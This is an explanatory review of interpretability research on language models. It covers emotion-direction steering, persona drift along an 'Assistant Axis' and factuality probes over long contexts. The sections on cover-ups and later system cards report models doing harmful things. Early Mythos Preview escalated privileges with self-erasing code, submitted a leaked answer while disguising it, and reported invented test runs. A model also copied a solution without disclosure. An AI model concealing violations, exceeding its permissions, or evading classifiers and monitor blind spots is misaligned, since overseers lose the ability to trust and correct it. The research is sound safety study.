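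Sampling continuations from a truncated transcript of a failure can take far fewer runs than waiting for new failures. If a model does something destructive once in 10,000 sessions, collecting 50 incidents takes about half a million sessions for each steering condition. If half of the continuations from a truncated transcript repeat the action, about 100 continuations are enough. The text before the cut is also identical in every condition, so it cannot explain a difference between them. However, the measured rates apply only to situations that have already gone wrong once, not to ordinary use.

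The researchers tested many directions, including some for personality traits, and found three groups with reliable effects. They also measured the same directions in unsteered sessions, comparing the steps before a destructive action with those before a pause for thought in otherwise similar transcripts.

| Directions | Deliberation when added | Destructive actions when added | Level before unsteered destructive actions |
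|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as peaceful and relaxed | Less | More | Higher |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer | Lower |
| Careful traits, such as perfectionist, cautious and analytical | More | Fewer | Lower |

Positive directions seem to push the model to act at once, and negative ones seem to make it stop and think. When the model reasoned before acting, it was less likely to do damage, apparently because reasoning made the risks more salient. Anthropic suggests an analogy with people, who ruminate and feel less able to act when their mood is low.

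This evidence is stronger than the evidence from the failure episodes because the steering results agree with the unsteered readings. Anthropic measured each effect as the rate under positive steering minus the rate under negative steering, so any damage that steering does equally in both directions cancels out. Anthropic doesn't mention a comparison with random directions, but generic disruption would be unlikely to make destructive actions more common along one set of emotions and less common along another. The researchers used an earlier version of Mythos Preview in which the problem was more pronounced, so the effects may not be the same size in the final version.

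The result also suggests that calm doesn't always make models safer. Suppressing "calm" and strengthening "desperate" reportedly made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to blackmail, whereas here "peaceful" and "relaxed" made damage more likely. Blackmail in that test requires a deliberate plan, but a model may run a destructive command simply because it doesn't pause first. Steering every session towards calm could therefore make blackmail less likely but destructive commands more likely.

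Anthropic used truncated transcripts again to see where the misbehaviour came from. It had both the finished model and the pretrained model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, continue them. The finished model cheated on tasks and behaved overeagerly more often, but it took destructive actions and concealed things modestly less often. Training as an assistant therefore cannot be the whole source of the destructive actions. However, the finished model had written the transcripts, so the pretrained model may have been picking up subtle signs of misbehaviour already in them.

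### Two cover-ups

In rare cases, early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then hid the violation. Anthropic examined two of these cases, both from internal Claude Code sessions. It has not seen the behaviour in the final version.

In one case, the model needed to edit files it had no permission to change. After a long search, it found that code inserted into a configuration file would run with privileges the model was not supposed to have. It called the approach "sneaky" in its own text. As it planned, features for backdoors and malware were active, and the verbalizer's descriptions conveyed mounting excitement. The model also designed the code to erase itself after running. A comment in the code said this was to keep later file comparisons clean, which was technically plausible. As the clean-up ran, features for strategic manipulation were active, and the verbalizer described an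 attempt to avoid detection.

In the other failure, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer. Anthropic believes this part was an accident, because no worrying features were active as the model wrote the search. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for possessing privileged information became strongly active. The model submitted the leaked figure without saying where it came from. It also widened the figure's confidence interval (the stated range of uncertainty), reasoning that this should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion were active at that point.

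In the second episode, it is almost possible to tell when the model's internal state changed, because the worrying features appear only after the answer does. However, these features may reflect little more than the model's situation. The model did have privileged information, and a feature that detects this would also be active in an honest model about to confess. The features for avoiding suspicion are harder to explain this way, but the model's visible reasoning had already shown this motive.

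Similar behaviour is uncommon in more recent models. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to reach a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In these cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task.

### Emotions or situations

For the unprovable inequality and the dead tool, the card reports emotion directions but no SAE features. For the cover-ups, it reports SAE features and the verbalizer's descriptions but no emotion directions. Hiranya Peiris, an astrophysicist at Cambridge, points out this gap in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* and argues that it obscures an important question. The emotion directions might capture states that drive behaviour much as emotions do. Or the model might represent its situation, including how few options it has left, whether anyone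 is watching and whether an action can be undone, and the emotion directions might pick up only the part of this that people describe in emotional words.

Suppose, as a toy example, that a model represented its situation with three numbers: how few options remain, how risky the next step is and how much it has to hide. Stories about desperate people differ from other stories mainly in the first number, so the "desperate" direction would be close to (1, 0, 0). A model stuck on a proof, at (5, 1, 0), would have a projection of 5 on that direction. A model concealing a violation, at (0, 1, 5), would have a projection of 0, although its state is just as far from neutral. Steering could still change what either model does, because adding the direction would make it represent its options as fewer.

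Emotion probes could have a large blind spot in a real model. Anthropic's 171 emotion directions span at most 171 dimensions. If the residual stream had 5,000 dimensions, at least 4,829 would be at right angles to every emotion direction, and the probes would miss anything the model encoded there.

Peiris draws most of her evidence from the card itself. "Paranoia" is an emotion and "perfectionist" is a personality trait, yet steering along either makes the model deliberate more. She thinks both move it into a careful, risk-aware context. In the inequality episode, the "desperate" signal falls as soon as the model has a way forward, even an illegitimate one, and the "satisfied" signal rises over a wrong proof. The signals seem to track whether the model has a way forward. She also cites a test of which tasks the model prefers. Emotion probe readings on preferred tasks correlated with arousal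 (0.35 to 0.43 across models), while their correlation with valence ranged from −0.14 to 0.22, which looks more like engagement than pleasure.

The wrong proof is weaker evidence than she suggests. Emotions depend on what a person believes, so a student who has not noticed a mistake may feel satisfied when handing in the exam. If the model represented its proof as finished, both accounts predict the same readings. The overlap between paranoia and perfectionism is not decisive either, because a frightened person and a meticulous one may both double-check.

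Peiris's argument from inconsistency is stronger. Negative emotions appear to protect against destructive actions but to precede reward hacking. One could reply that desperation has different effects from frustration or paranoia. Peiris answers that an account is difficult to refute if its defenders can assign a new emotion to each new result. This is fair, but her own account has the same weakness, because almost any pattern of behaviour can be explained afterwards as a response to a different situation. Neither account can be used to make precise predictions until someone specifies the situational dimensions in advance and measures them.

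Peiris also reports that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards "desperate" increased reward hacking without making its text sound desperate. Steering it away from "calm" also increased hacking, but filled the text with capitals and interruptions. She thinks desperation would show in the text if it were the cause. But the "functional emotions" that Anthropic describes can influence a choice without being visible in the text. Berg and Kaiser's zone experiment, in which the words never changed, is a clear example of a hidden state doing so. Later in the paper, Peiris cites the "desperate" result as a case where steering changed the model's tone but not its behaviour. That reverses her earlier description, in which hacking rose and the tone stayed composed, and removes the support for her warning that steering towards calm may change only how a model sounds.

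### What can be said for the causal reading

Peiris concludes that the situation produces both the "desperate" signal and the reward hack, and that neither causes the other. The steering results count against the second claim. In the truncated transcripts and in the blackmail test on Sonnet 4.5, behaviour changed when researchers moved the activations along certain directions, even though the text describing the situation stayed the same. Something along those directions therefore affects what the model does. Peiris can reply that steering altered the model's representation of its situation, and nothing in the card rules this out. That would change what we think the directions represent, but they would still influence behaviour.

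Berg and Kaiser found that steering worked about as well on Maya's visits, which independently supports the situational reading. A signal tied to a place, regardless of who went there, looks more like a judgement about circumstances than a mood.

Testing whether the "desperate" state contributed to the failures requires a different experiment. Researchers could cut the inequality transcript just before the model settles on its shortcut, subtract the "desperate" direction, and count how often the model still takes the shortcut. As a control, they could repeat this with directions for unrelated concepts. If the rate fell only when they subtracted "desperate", the state would have contributed to the shortcut in that case, even if "desperate" is the wrong name for it.

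The dispute matters less for monitoring than for steering, because an internal state can help detect a failure without causing it. Anthropic, for example, sometimes used signs of negative affect to find and fix badly framed training tasks. But if concealment doesn't change activity along the emotion directions, a monitor built on them will miss the cases that matter most.

### The proposed test and the later system cards

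Peiris proposes to run both sets of tools on the same episodes. Running emotion probes on the two cover-ups would show whether the probes respond at all while features for concealment are active. The self-erasing code is an especially good test because the verbalizer's descriptions change from excitement to strategy partway through. If her account is right, the emotion readings should go flat at that point, whereas she thinks they should persist if the emotional account is right. She would also measure SAE features on the failure episodes to see whether features for reward hacking become active before "desperate" rises.

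A third check measures the angles between existing directions, so it needs no new episodes. Anthropic reports that the SAE feature for "unsafe and risky code" is most similar to the directions for "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", with a cosine similarity of 0.13 to each. The square of 0.13 is 0.017, so each emotion accounts for under 2% of the feature's squared length. The overlap is small but probably real, because two random directions in 5,000 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.014. Peiris wants the same calculation done for features such as avoiding suspicion.

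These tests would be more useful for the question about monitoring than for the question about causes. Flat emotion readings during the cover-ups would show that emotion probes miss this kind of concealment, but not what "desperate" does in a model that is stuck. The order of events would not settle the question about causes either, because a model could represent the possibility of cheating early and act on it only once "desperate" had built up. Peiris, however, holds that desperation is a correlate and not a cause if features for reward hacking become active before or together with "desperate".

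The tools also may not match the two accounts neatly. In one training episode, a bug had left Mythos Preview without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. An SAE feature for guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing was active while it considered emptying them. SAE features can evidently have emotional content too, so finding them active in a cover-up would not by itself favour the situational account.

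According to the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic ran probes, including emotion probes, on every transcript during most of the later stages of training, then applied a verbalizer to the transcripts they flagged. To the researchers' surprise, a probe for "feeling bored" flagged a transcript in which a coding agent was working in a project whose version history contained the finished solution. The task did not forbid looking at it. The model used the solution, justified the result as ordinary engineering and did not mention the source in its report. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to reasoning that had to look like good practice.

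An emotion probe was high in this episode, which involved some concealment, so the emotion directions are not always inactive in such cases. But Anthropic found the episode because the probe was high, and that kind of search cannot find the cover-ups Peiris is worried about, in which every emotion probe stays low. Boredom is also not an obvious motive for copying a solution, and the probe may have been responding to something about long, routine coding work. Anthropic reports emotion probe and verbalizer results but no SAE features, so the episode completes only part of Peiris's test.

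Another episode in the June card fits the emotional account better. A probe for "feeling resigned" flagged a very long programming session, and each time the model decided to wind down, the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned tiredness and a growing risk of errors. The model never mentioned fatigue in its text. In another transcript, the model stopped an exhaustive search after a single step, and the descriptions mentioned a token budget about to run out, though 2.43 million tokens remained. A mistaken belief about the budget would explain the early stop without any emotion. Anthropic warns that such descriptions do not establish what the model acted on.

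SAE features may be less reliable than the proposed test assumes. Anthropic tried and failed to use them to detect whether a version of Mythos 5 was representing the program that graded its work, although the verbalizer and simple probes both found signs that it was. Anthropic suspects that its autoencoders lacked a suitable feature or that its method of interpreting features was inadequate. A comparison in which no relevant SAE feature activated would therefore be hard to interpret.

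Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1 analyzes the model's internals using only the verbalizer, applied to an early version. In one session, the model was rewriting the computer opponent in a browser game and could not run code, but it reported that one strategy had won decisively "in my runs". At those tokens, the verbalizer described the account as invented, with no run having taken place. The descriptions did not mention fear or guilt, as the situational account would predict, but the investigating program had been instructed to look for mismatches between the model's words and its internal representations, such as a fabricated result.

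## Drift away from the assistant persona in conversation

A conversation can also change which character a model plays. The default is a helpful assistant, but after a long exchange about loneliness or machine consciousness, some models begin to write like a devoted companion or a mystic.

### Why a model has other characters available

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from speeches, novels, forum arguments and much else. It can predict a person's next words better if it represents that person's beliefs, goals and manner. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model therefore learns many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They credit the idea to earlier writers.

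Some of their evidence comes from the side effects of fine-tuning. A model trained to write insecure code also starts to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. On this account, someone who plants security holes is probably malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more likely. If the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, the wider malice does not appear, although the code is much the same. Stock characters from fiction also appear. When the researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in stories about AI takeover. Its training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal.

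*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes later training as making the assistant more likely without removing the other characters. If so, context can make another character more likely than the assistant without changing the weights. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) also discusses the suggestion that the assistant is an underspecified fictional character whose gaps the model fills with patterns from its training data. Personal conversations probably reach those gaps sooner than coding requests do.

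The main rival explanations differ in how much agency they attribute to the network itself. The "shoggoth" view, named after a monster from horror fiction, holds that the network has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. The "operating system" view treats the network as a neutral simulator, so any goals belong to the character. The "router" view falls between these two. It holds that training builds a simple mechanism that switches between characters to serve some aim, such as keeping users engaged, even if no single character has that aim. Alternatively, a second humanlike character may be playing the Assistant, or the model may be simulating a whole story in which a helpful assistant goes bad.

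We can't tell which of these accounts is right from drift alone. Suppose a lonely user talks to a model for an hour and the model starts to write like a romantic partner. A neutral simulator would do this because the text now reads like a scene between two people who are close, a router would do it because companions keep people talking, and a storyteller would do it because the plot was heading that way.

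When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the request as if it were part of a computer file. This is weak evidence against a hidden agent that pursues its own goals everywhere. But the Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message about a coin toss, where heads meant a task Claude likes and tails one it dislikes. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The pretrained version was typically close to even across many variants of the test. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that models can recognise their own writing only after training beyond pretraining. This further training therefore seems to do more than select a character the model learned in pretraining.

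### How researchers found the Assistant Axis

If a model enacts characters, its activations should differ from one character to the next. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues tested this in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With Claude's help, they drew up 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan, and wrote five instructions for each. Using a set of 240 questions, they collected 1,200 answers from each model in each role and another 1,200 from the model as itself. A judge model discarded answers that did not express the role and separated those that fully adopted it from those that still mentioned being an AI. The researchers then averaged the residual stream over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role.

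The researchers then subtracted the average of the fully adopted roles from the average for the default assistant:

a = mean(default assistant) − mean(fully adopted roles)

This direction, a, is the Assistant Axis. A high projection onto it means the model's activations resemble those of its default character. Lu and colleagues call a falling projection "persona drift".

The researchers also computed the principal components of the role vectors without using the default assistant. In all three models, the first component ran from roles such as bard and ghost to roles such as reviewer and analyst. The default assistant lay only 3% of the range from one end of this component, but at least 27% from either end of each of the next nine. The first component and the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

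So the 275 characters on the list differ mainly in how much they resemble the assistant. A list with fewer characters such as ghosts and leviathans might have produced a different first component, although the team found a similar one when it repeated the analysis with 240 personality traits. The researchers prefer the subtraction to the component because in another model, Llama 3.1 70B, the first component did not clearly distinguish the assistant.

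The axis seems to come largely from pretraining. In the pretrained version of Gemma, the first component was almost the same, with a similarity of 0.93, but this evidence is weakened because the pretrained model was given answers that the finished model had written. In a better test, Lu and colleagues steered pretrained models towards the Assistant end while the models completed phrases such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer religious callings, as the persona-selection account would predict.

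Steering the finished models away from the Assistant end made them more likely to stop identifying as AI systems. Qwen normally named its developer when asked to act as an economist and say where it came from, but under steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Gemma and Llama produce mystical, theatrical prose whatever role they were given.

### Which conversations cause drift

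Lu and colleagues tested whether models move along the axis without steering by having other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. The tested model received no instructions beyond the user's messages. Three different models played the user in separate runs, in case one had peculiar habits.

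Coding conversations kept all three models near the Assistant end. Therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved them away from it with every simulated user. Llama drifted most in philosophical discussions. Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing tasks, probably because users asked for particular creative voices.

Sorting the user messages by their effect showed that requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions went with high projections. Projections were low after a user disclosed emotional distress, demanded to know what the model's existence feels like, accused it of performing a trained routine, or asked for prose in a distinctive voice. One example in Anthropic's summary of the study is a user who complains that a draft sounds like a tweet and asks for something more personal.

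Lu and colleagues also tested how well the latest user message predicts the model's position on the axis. They turned each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fitted a regression on 15,000 messages per model. The embeddings explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next answer fell, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. They conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position.

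The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The messages came from all four areas, and an embedding easily distinguishes a message about grief from one about code. If each conversation had its own level, with some noise from turn to turn, the topic would predict the level well but the changes hardly at all, which is roughly the reported result. A regression that also included the model's previous position would show whether a drifted state persists on its own.

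### Drift and harmful answers

A model can move away from the assistant persona without causing harm, for example by playing a pirate while staying polite. To measure the risk, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to make 2,750 opening exchanges. After each one they asked 440 harmful questions, one at a time, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The model gave harmful answers more often when the opening exchange had moved it further from the Assistant end. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position explains about 15–27% of the variation in the harmful-answer rate.

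Harmfulness depends on the role as well as its distance from the assistant. Angel and demon lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Near the Assistant end, harmful answers were very rare, so a low projection is better understood as the loss of a safeguard than as a sign of bad intent. Because the experiment produced low projections by assigning roles, it does not measure how often a model that has drifted during an ordinary conversation would give harmful answers to the same questions.

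The study supports this with individual cases. In one, a simulated user in emotional distress grew attached to Llama 3.3 70B. The model was cautious at first and described its job as answering questions. Later it told the user that it had never interacted with anyone like them, and its projection slowly fell. Towards the end, the user no longer wanted to talk to anyone else and spoke of leaving the world behind. Llama endorsed the idea without recognising an emergency. In a similar conversation, Qwen promised a withdrawn user that it would stay with them forever, and missed a possible allusion to suicide.

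The researchers replayed both conversations with the same user messages and with activation capping, which changes activations only when their projection leaves a normal range. This time Llama identified the user's words as signs of serious distress, and both models gently encouraged contact with other people. Few studies come closer to removing such a state from the context where it arose and observing that the behaviour stops. However, the models' earlier replies also changed in the replay, so the text leading up to the critical moment was different too. The result shows that keeping a model near its default throughout a conversation can prevent a bad ending, but it doesn't show that the activations at the last turn caused the original ending.

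### What rests on simulated users

All the results on topics and messages come from simulated users, who may not write as people do. Researchers read every transcript to check that it seemed natural, but the simulating model's instructions gave its purpose as "evoking interesting persona behavior". It was also instructed to avoid pleasantries and usually keep to two sentences, so it may press harder than a real user would.

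The comparison between topics is fairly reliable, because the same instructions applied to coding and to therapy. The amount of drift is less certain. In terms of the sum over contexts given earlier, the study provides evidence about what happens in certain contexts but almost none about how common those contexts are in real conversations. The axis and the test with harmful questions do not depend on simulated users. The three models are small by current standards and did not use extended reasoning, so frontier models may drift more or less.

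### Persona drift in long coding sessions

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, May 2026), a benchmark, seems to contradict the finding that coding keeps models stable. It uses 57 real sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, donated by 29 users. Most of the sessions involve software, and a few involve research or writing.

The method is to copy the context at some point in a session, ask the model an unrelated question in the copy, and discard the copy so that no question can affect a later measurement. The main set has five questions, including what the model's favourite programming language is and whether it ever tires of helping with bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores each answer from 0, for a model that states a personal preference or experience outright, to 3, for a fully assistant-like answer. As a control, the model answers the same question after meaningless filler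 text with the same length and number of turns as the session. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

After filler, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it had no favourite programming language in the way people do. Late in a real session, it said its favourite was Python because the feedback is instant.

Ding and colleagues tested 23 models at up to 12 points in one session of 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps (the individual messages exchanged while the agent works). Seventeen models had a gap of at least 0.30. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 points, the gap ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B. Neither the developer nor the use of reasoning predicted the size of the gap. In September 2026 tests on a sample of sessions, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude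 Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6, so newer models are not always steadier.

Control questions such as seven times eight produced no gap in 21 of 22 models. Questions about the model's name or whether it is a person produced very little, so the models still identified themselves almost as usual. In a later run on Claude Sonnet 5, the model's own session, the same session in shuffled order, and text from an unrelated session all had about the same effect. Real coding work seems to make a model talk more personally, regardless of the specific task.

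Small gaps on this scale mean little because they depend on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 had an average gap of 0.165 according to the main judge. But averages from five judges ranged from −0.116 to 0.166, and their combined estimate was 0.037, about 1% of the scale. Large gaps depend less on the judge. At one point in the session, Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.90 according to the main judge and 0.82 according to GPT-5, based on the same 250 answers.

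A gap near zero can also be misleading. Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 0.88 out of 3 after filler, so it was already stating preferences freely and its score had little room to fall. Ding and colleagues nevertheless treat its gap of −0.05 as a puzzling exception to the drift in other Claude models. The scale counts any stated preference as a departure from the assistant persona, although a developer may be happy for its assistant to have preferences.

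The practical effects were modest. When asked for a single command with no introduction, four Claude models followed the instruction less often after a real session than after filler, by 17.5 to 52.9 percentage points. Drift cannot fully explain these declines, because Opus 4.1 fell 17.5 points with no drift gap. Many newer models follow strict formats nearly perfectly even after a long session. The benchmark did not measure whether models become more willing to do harm.

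### Whether the two studies conflict

Ding and colleagues describe their result as the opposite of the Assistant Axis result. Both teams tested Qwen 3 32B, which allows the most direct comparison. The model stayed near the Assistant end in simulated coding conversations, but it had a positive drift gap in all 57 donated sessions, and the average gap was 0.47.

What the teams measured, and when, explains the difference in results more than session length does, because most of the drift in the long sessions appears early. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while the model was helping with code. Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask a personal question, similar to the messages that moved models away from the assistant in the first study. Filler text before the same question had a weaker effect, so a coding session apparently leaves a model more inclined to answer personally when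 asked. The model could still have behaved exactly like its default self until then.

The source of the text may also contribute. Each model wrote its own replies in the simulated conversations, but the 23 models read a session in which Claude had written the agent's side, and some may have been imitating Claude's manner.

Ding and colleagues found that recent session text lowered Qwen's projection on the Assistant Axis compared with an empty context. When they steered the model back along the axis at one layer, the projection recovered, but the answers did not become more assistant-like. This suggests that a model's position on the axis and its willingness to state preferences are partly separate. The test is weak, though, because it used only three nonzero steering strengths, and Lu and colleagues had to intervene at several layers at once before capping had a useful effect.

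The findings therefore conflict less than they appear to. Coding keeps a model close to its default character while the coding lasts, but afterward the model may still talk about itself differently than it would in a new chat. Recording the projection throughout the donated sessions, and again at each personal question, would test this.

### Gradual drift or a sharp switch

Individual conversations may switch suddenly rather than drift gradually. The curves for therapy and philosophy don't show which happens, because they average up to 100 conversations, and an average can fall gradually even if no single conversation does. For example, if ten conversations each drop from 10 to 0 in one step, the first at turn 1, the second at turn 2 and so on, their average falls by 1 per turn.

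The individual cases do show slow declines. Llama's projection fell over many turns as the distressed user's messages became more extreme. Another user, whose family was worried, pressed Qwen about its consciousness, and Qwen went from hedging to calling the user a pioneer. Both users escalated gradually, so the models may have been following their messages.

A model can also move quickly toward or away from the assistant persona. When a user began by telling Qwen to play a broker of inside information, its projection started far from the assistant. It moved back toward the assistant as the user asked for ordinary explanations, and away again when the user asked about the character's background. Qwen had complied with earlier unethical requests, but after enough explanations its projection returned to the normal range, and Qwen then refused half the time to help with a fake passport.

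The coding sessions show an early shift followed by a plateau. Ding and colleagues measured the drift gap in four Claude models at closely spaced points near the start of the long session, with 25 answers per condition:

| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
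| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Each figure is uncertain by roughly 0.2 to 0.5, so the later ups and downs may be noise. Sonnet 4.5 had shifted after one step, and Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 by step 25. Across the 57 sessions, the gap in Sonnet 5 was slightly larger in the first third than in the last.

The data show gradual drift in some emotional and philosophical conversations and, in coding sessions, a quick shift that then levels off. They do not show that length alone pushes a model steadily further from its default. They also do not show a switch in the strict sense, where one small cue moves the model abruptly between two separate states, because neither study varied a single cue while keeping the rest of the conversation the same.

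Shortening the context does not reliably end the drift. Coding agents periodically replace older messages with a summary, and across 169 such events the average gap hardly changed. A short reminder works much better. The reminder was an exchange of about 78 tokens that restated what the model was and gave an example of a terse reply. On a sample of 10 sessions, Sonnet 5 scored 1.54 without it and 2.91 with it. Exchanges of the same form about unrelated matters, such as unit conversions, raised the score to between 1.90 and 2.16, so part of the benefit comes from any fresh, orderly exchange. The rest is hard to interpret, because the model was told in the reminder that it had no aesthetic preferences and was then asked about them.

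## How a long context changes what a model represents

A long context can also change how a model represents particular claims. After some conversations, a model accepts a false claim that it would reject in a fresh chat, and its activations change along with its answers. This can happen even when no one tells the model to change its answers. Similarly, agents can stop pursuing an assigned goal after many steps.

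The content of the context seems to matter more than its length. Length matters mostly when it adds more of the same content, such as further arguments or examples of a behaviour. Some effects keep growing over the range researchers tested, some reach full size within five turns, and others start slowly and then change quickly.

### A direction for factuality

Lampinen and colleagues, who ran the opposite-day experiment, describe such changes inside a model in the most detail. They prepared a set of yes/no questions, half with the correct answer "yes" and half with "no". Some were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as whether the model has conscious experiences.

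The researchers gave the model each question twice, once with "Yes" filled in as its answer and once with "No", and recorded the residual stream at the answer token. On 90% of the generic questions they fitted a logistic regression, a probe that gives each question-and-answer pair a score φ for how factual it looks. They kept the other 10% for testing. Their summary measure is the margin between true and false answers, added up over all the questions in a set:

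margin = Σ [φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer)]

Suppose the probe scores the true answer to a question at 3 and the false answer at −2. That question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later in the conversation are −1 and 2, the same question adds −3, because the probe now scores the false answer higher.

A probe fitted only in an empty context gives reversed readings on opposite day, when the model is supposed to reverse its answers. The probe may therefore detect which answer the model is supposed to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, still labelled according to the real facts, so the new direction had to separate true from false answers in both settings. This excludes one simple alternative explanation, but a conversation could change the expected answer in other ways that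 the control does not cover.

### Which conversations reversed the reading

The researchers then replayed two conversations to Gemma 3 27B, which had written neither of them. In one, an AI discusses its own consciousness. In the other, an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras, which some Indian traditions regard as energy centres in the body, and ends up calling itself a god. The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same in both. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it became negative. The model's accuracy changed in much the same way:

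| Questions | Empty context | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

People may dispute which answers about consciousness are correct, but the chakras questions are less ambiguous. The general-fact questions control for length because they followed the same text as the topic questions, and accuracy on them fell by only four points.

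Who had written the conversation made little difference. The reading reversed in a similar way when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's messages as close to the original as possible.

Stories changed the readings far less than the conversations did. In these tests, the user asked for a science fiction story and the model's turn contained one. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the readings, while one about a language model that shares Gemma's name and becomes conscious changed them more. So false content in the model's own turn is not enough to reverse the reading. The fictional framing probably prevents the reversal, but the researchers tested only two stories, and each was a single reply, with no user responding to its claims over several turns.

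In Gemma 3 27B, the probe could reliably detect factuality from about layer 24, and the reversal was fairly stable from that layer onwards. The 12B version showed similar but somewhat weaker changes, and the 4B version showed little change. In Qwen3 14B, the researchers could reproduce only the opposite-day result, because the model's accuracy on the consciousness questions was close to chance even in an empty context. The evidence for reversals in long conversations therefore comes from one family of models and a few conversations.

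The changes can also partly reverse within one exchange. The researchers added a final turn to the chakras conversation in which the user said the model was being evaluated and asked it to review its answers. The scripted reply criticised those answers. The margin for the chakras questions moved a long way back but did not become positive. The margin for general facts unexpectedly fell, though accuracy on them stayed at about 95%.

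The researchers also fitted a separate direction just before the answer and steered the model along it. In an empty context, this made the model more likely to answer "yes". After the chakras conversation, the same steering made "yes" less likely, but after the consciousness conversation it had roughly the same effect as in an empty context.

### A changed belief or a role

These reversals may mean that the conversation changes what the model treats as true, or that the model is playing a character and its activations follow what that character would assert. Lampinen and colleagues favour the second explanation. It fits the scripted argument between two copies of a model, where the measured representation changed with each speaker, because a model is unlikely to change its beliefs with every message. It also fits the weak effect of stories, because a narrator does not assert that the events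 in a story are true.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this more directly in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had models play historical characters, such as Darwin in 1882, whose beliefs conflict with modern knowledge. For each of 15 characters, they prepared two sets of false statements on the same topics: ones the character would have believed, such as that an invisible "aether" carries light waves, and ones the character would have rejected. Since both sets are false, a difference in how a model represents them should come from the role.

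A written description of the character was enough to make Llama 3.3 70B identify as that character every time it was asked. But the role barely changed the output of a probe trained on plain true and false statements. It slightly raised the scores of falsehoods the character believed relative to matched falsehoods, by 0.86 on the probe's scale with a description and 0.46 with 32 biographical questions and answers. Neutral facts, or biographical facts shuffled between characters, did not have this effect. The believed falsehoods still scored close to the other falsehoods and did not cross to the true side.

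To test whether the models would stand by such claims, the researchers also put a false claim in the model's own turn and then told the model that many experts disagreed. A version of Llama fine-tuned to play the character defended the claim only 14.2% of the time, and models given only a description or examples defended it even less often. The model often withdrew the claim while staying in character.

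The same tests detected a much larger change elsewhere, so these weak results are not simply due to an insensitive method. Training Llama on bad medical advice has harmful side effects in unrelated areas, as does training a model on insecure code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the medical training raised the scores of false claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities by 0.28. Fine-tuning on a character raised the scores of falsehoods the character believed by 0.05. The misaligned model defended its false claims 56% of the time.

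These findings make it less likely that role-play changes what a model treats as true, but they also count against the simple explanation that playing a character is enough to reverse a factuality reading. If it were, the Darwin description should have reversed the reading for the aether. The two contexts may differ in effect because of their content. The chakras conversation repeatedly asserts the kind of claim the researchers then test, while a character's biography leaves most of the period's beliefs unstated.

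The studies also used different models and probes. Lampinen and colleagues read activations at the model's own answer, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues mainly read them at the end of a statement in the user's message. Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when the statement was in the model's turn, so where they read activations probably does not explain the disagreement.

Both probes may also track something other than truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in the context. After many turns about the power of chakras, "yes" is the more likely next word, so a probe that detected likelihood would reverse too. Because the probe's reading and the model's answers changed together in the chakras conversation, that experiment cannot distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks likelihood.

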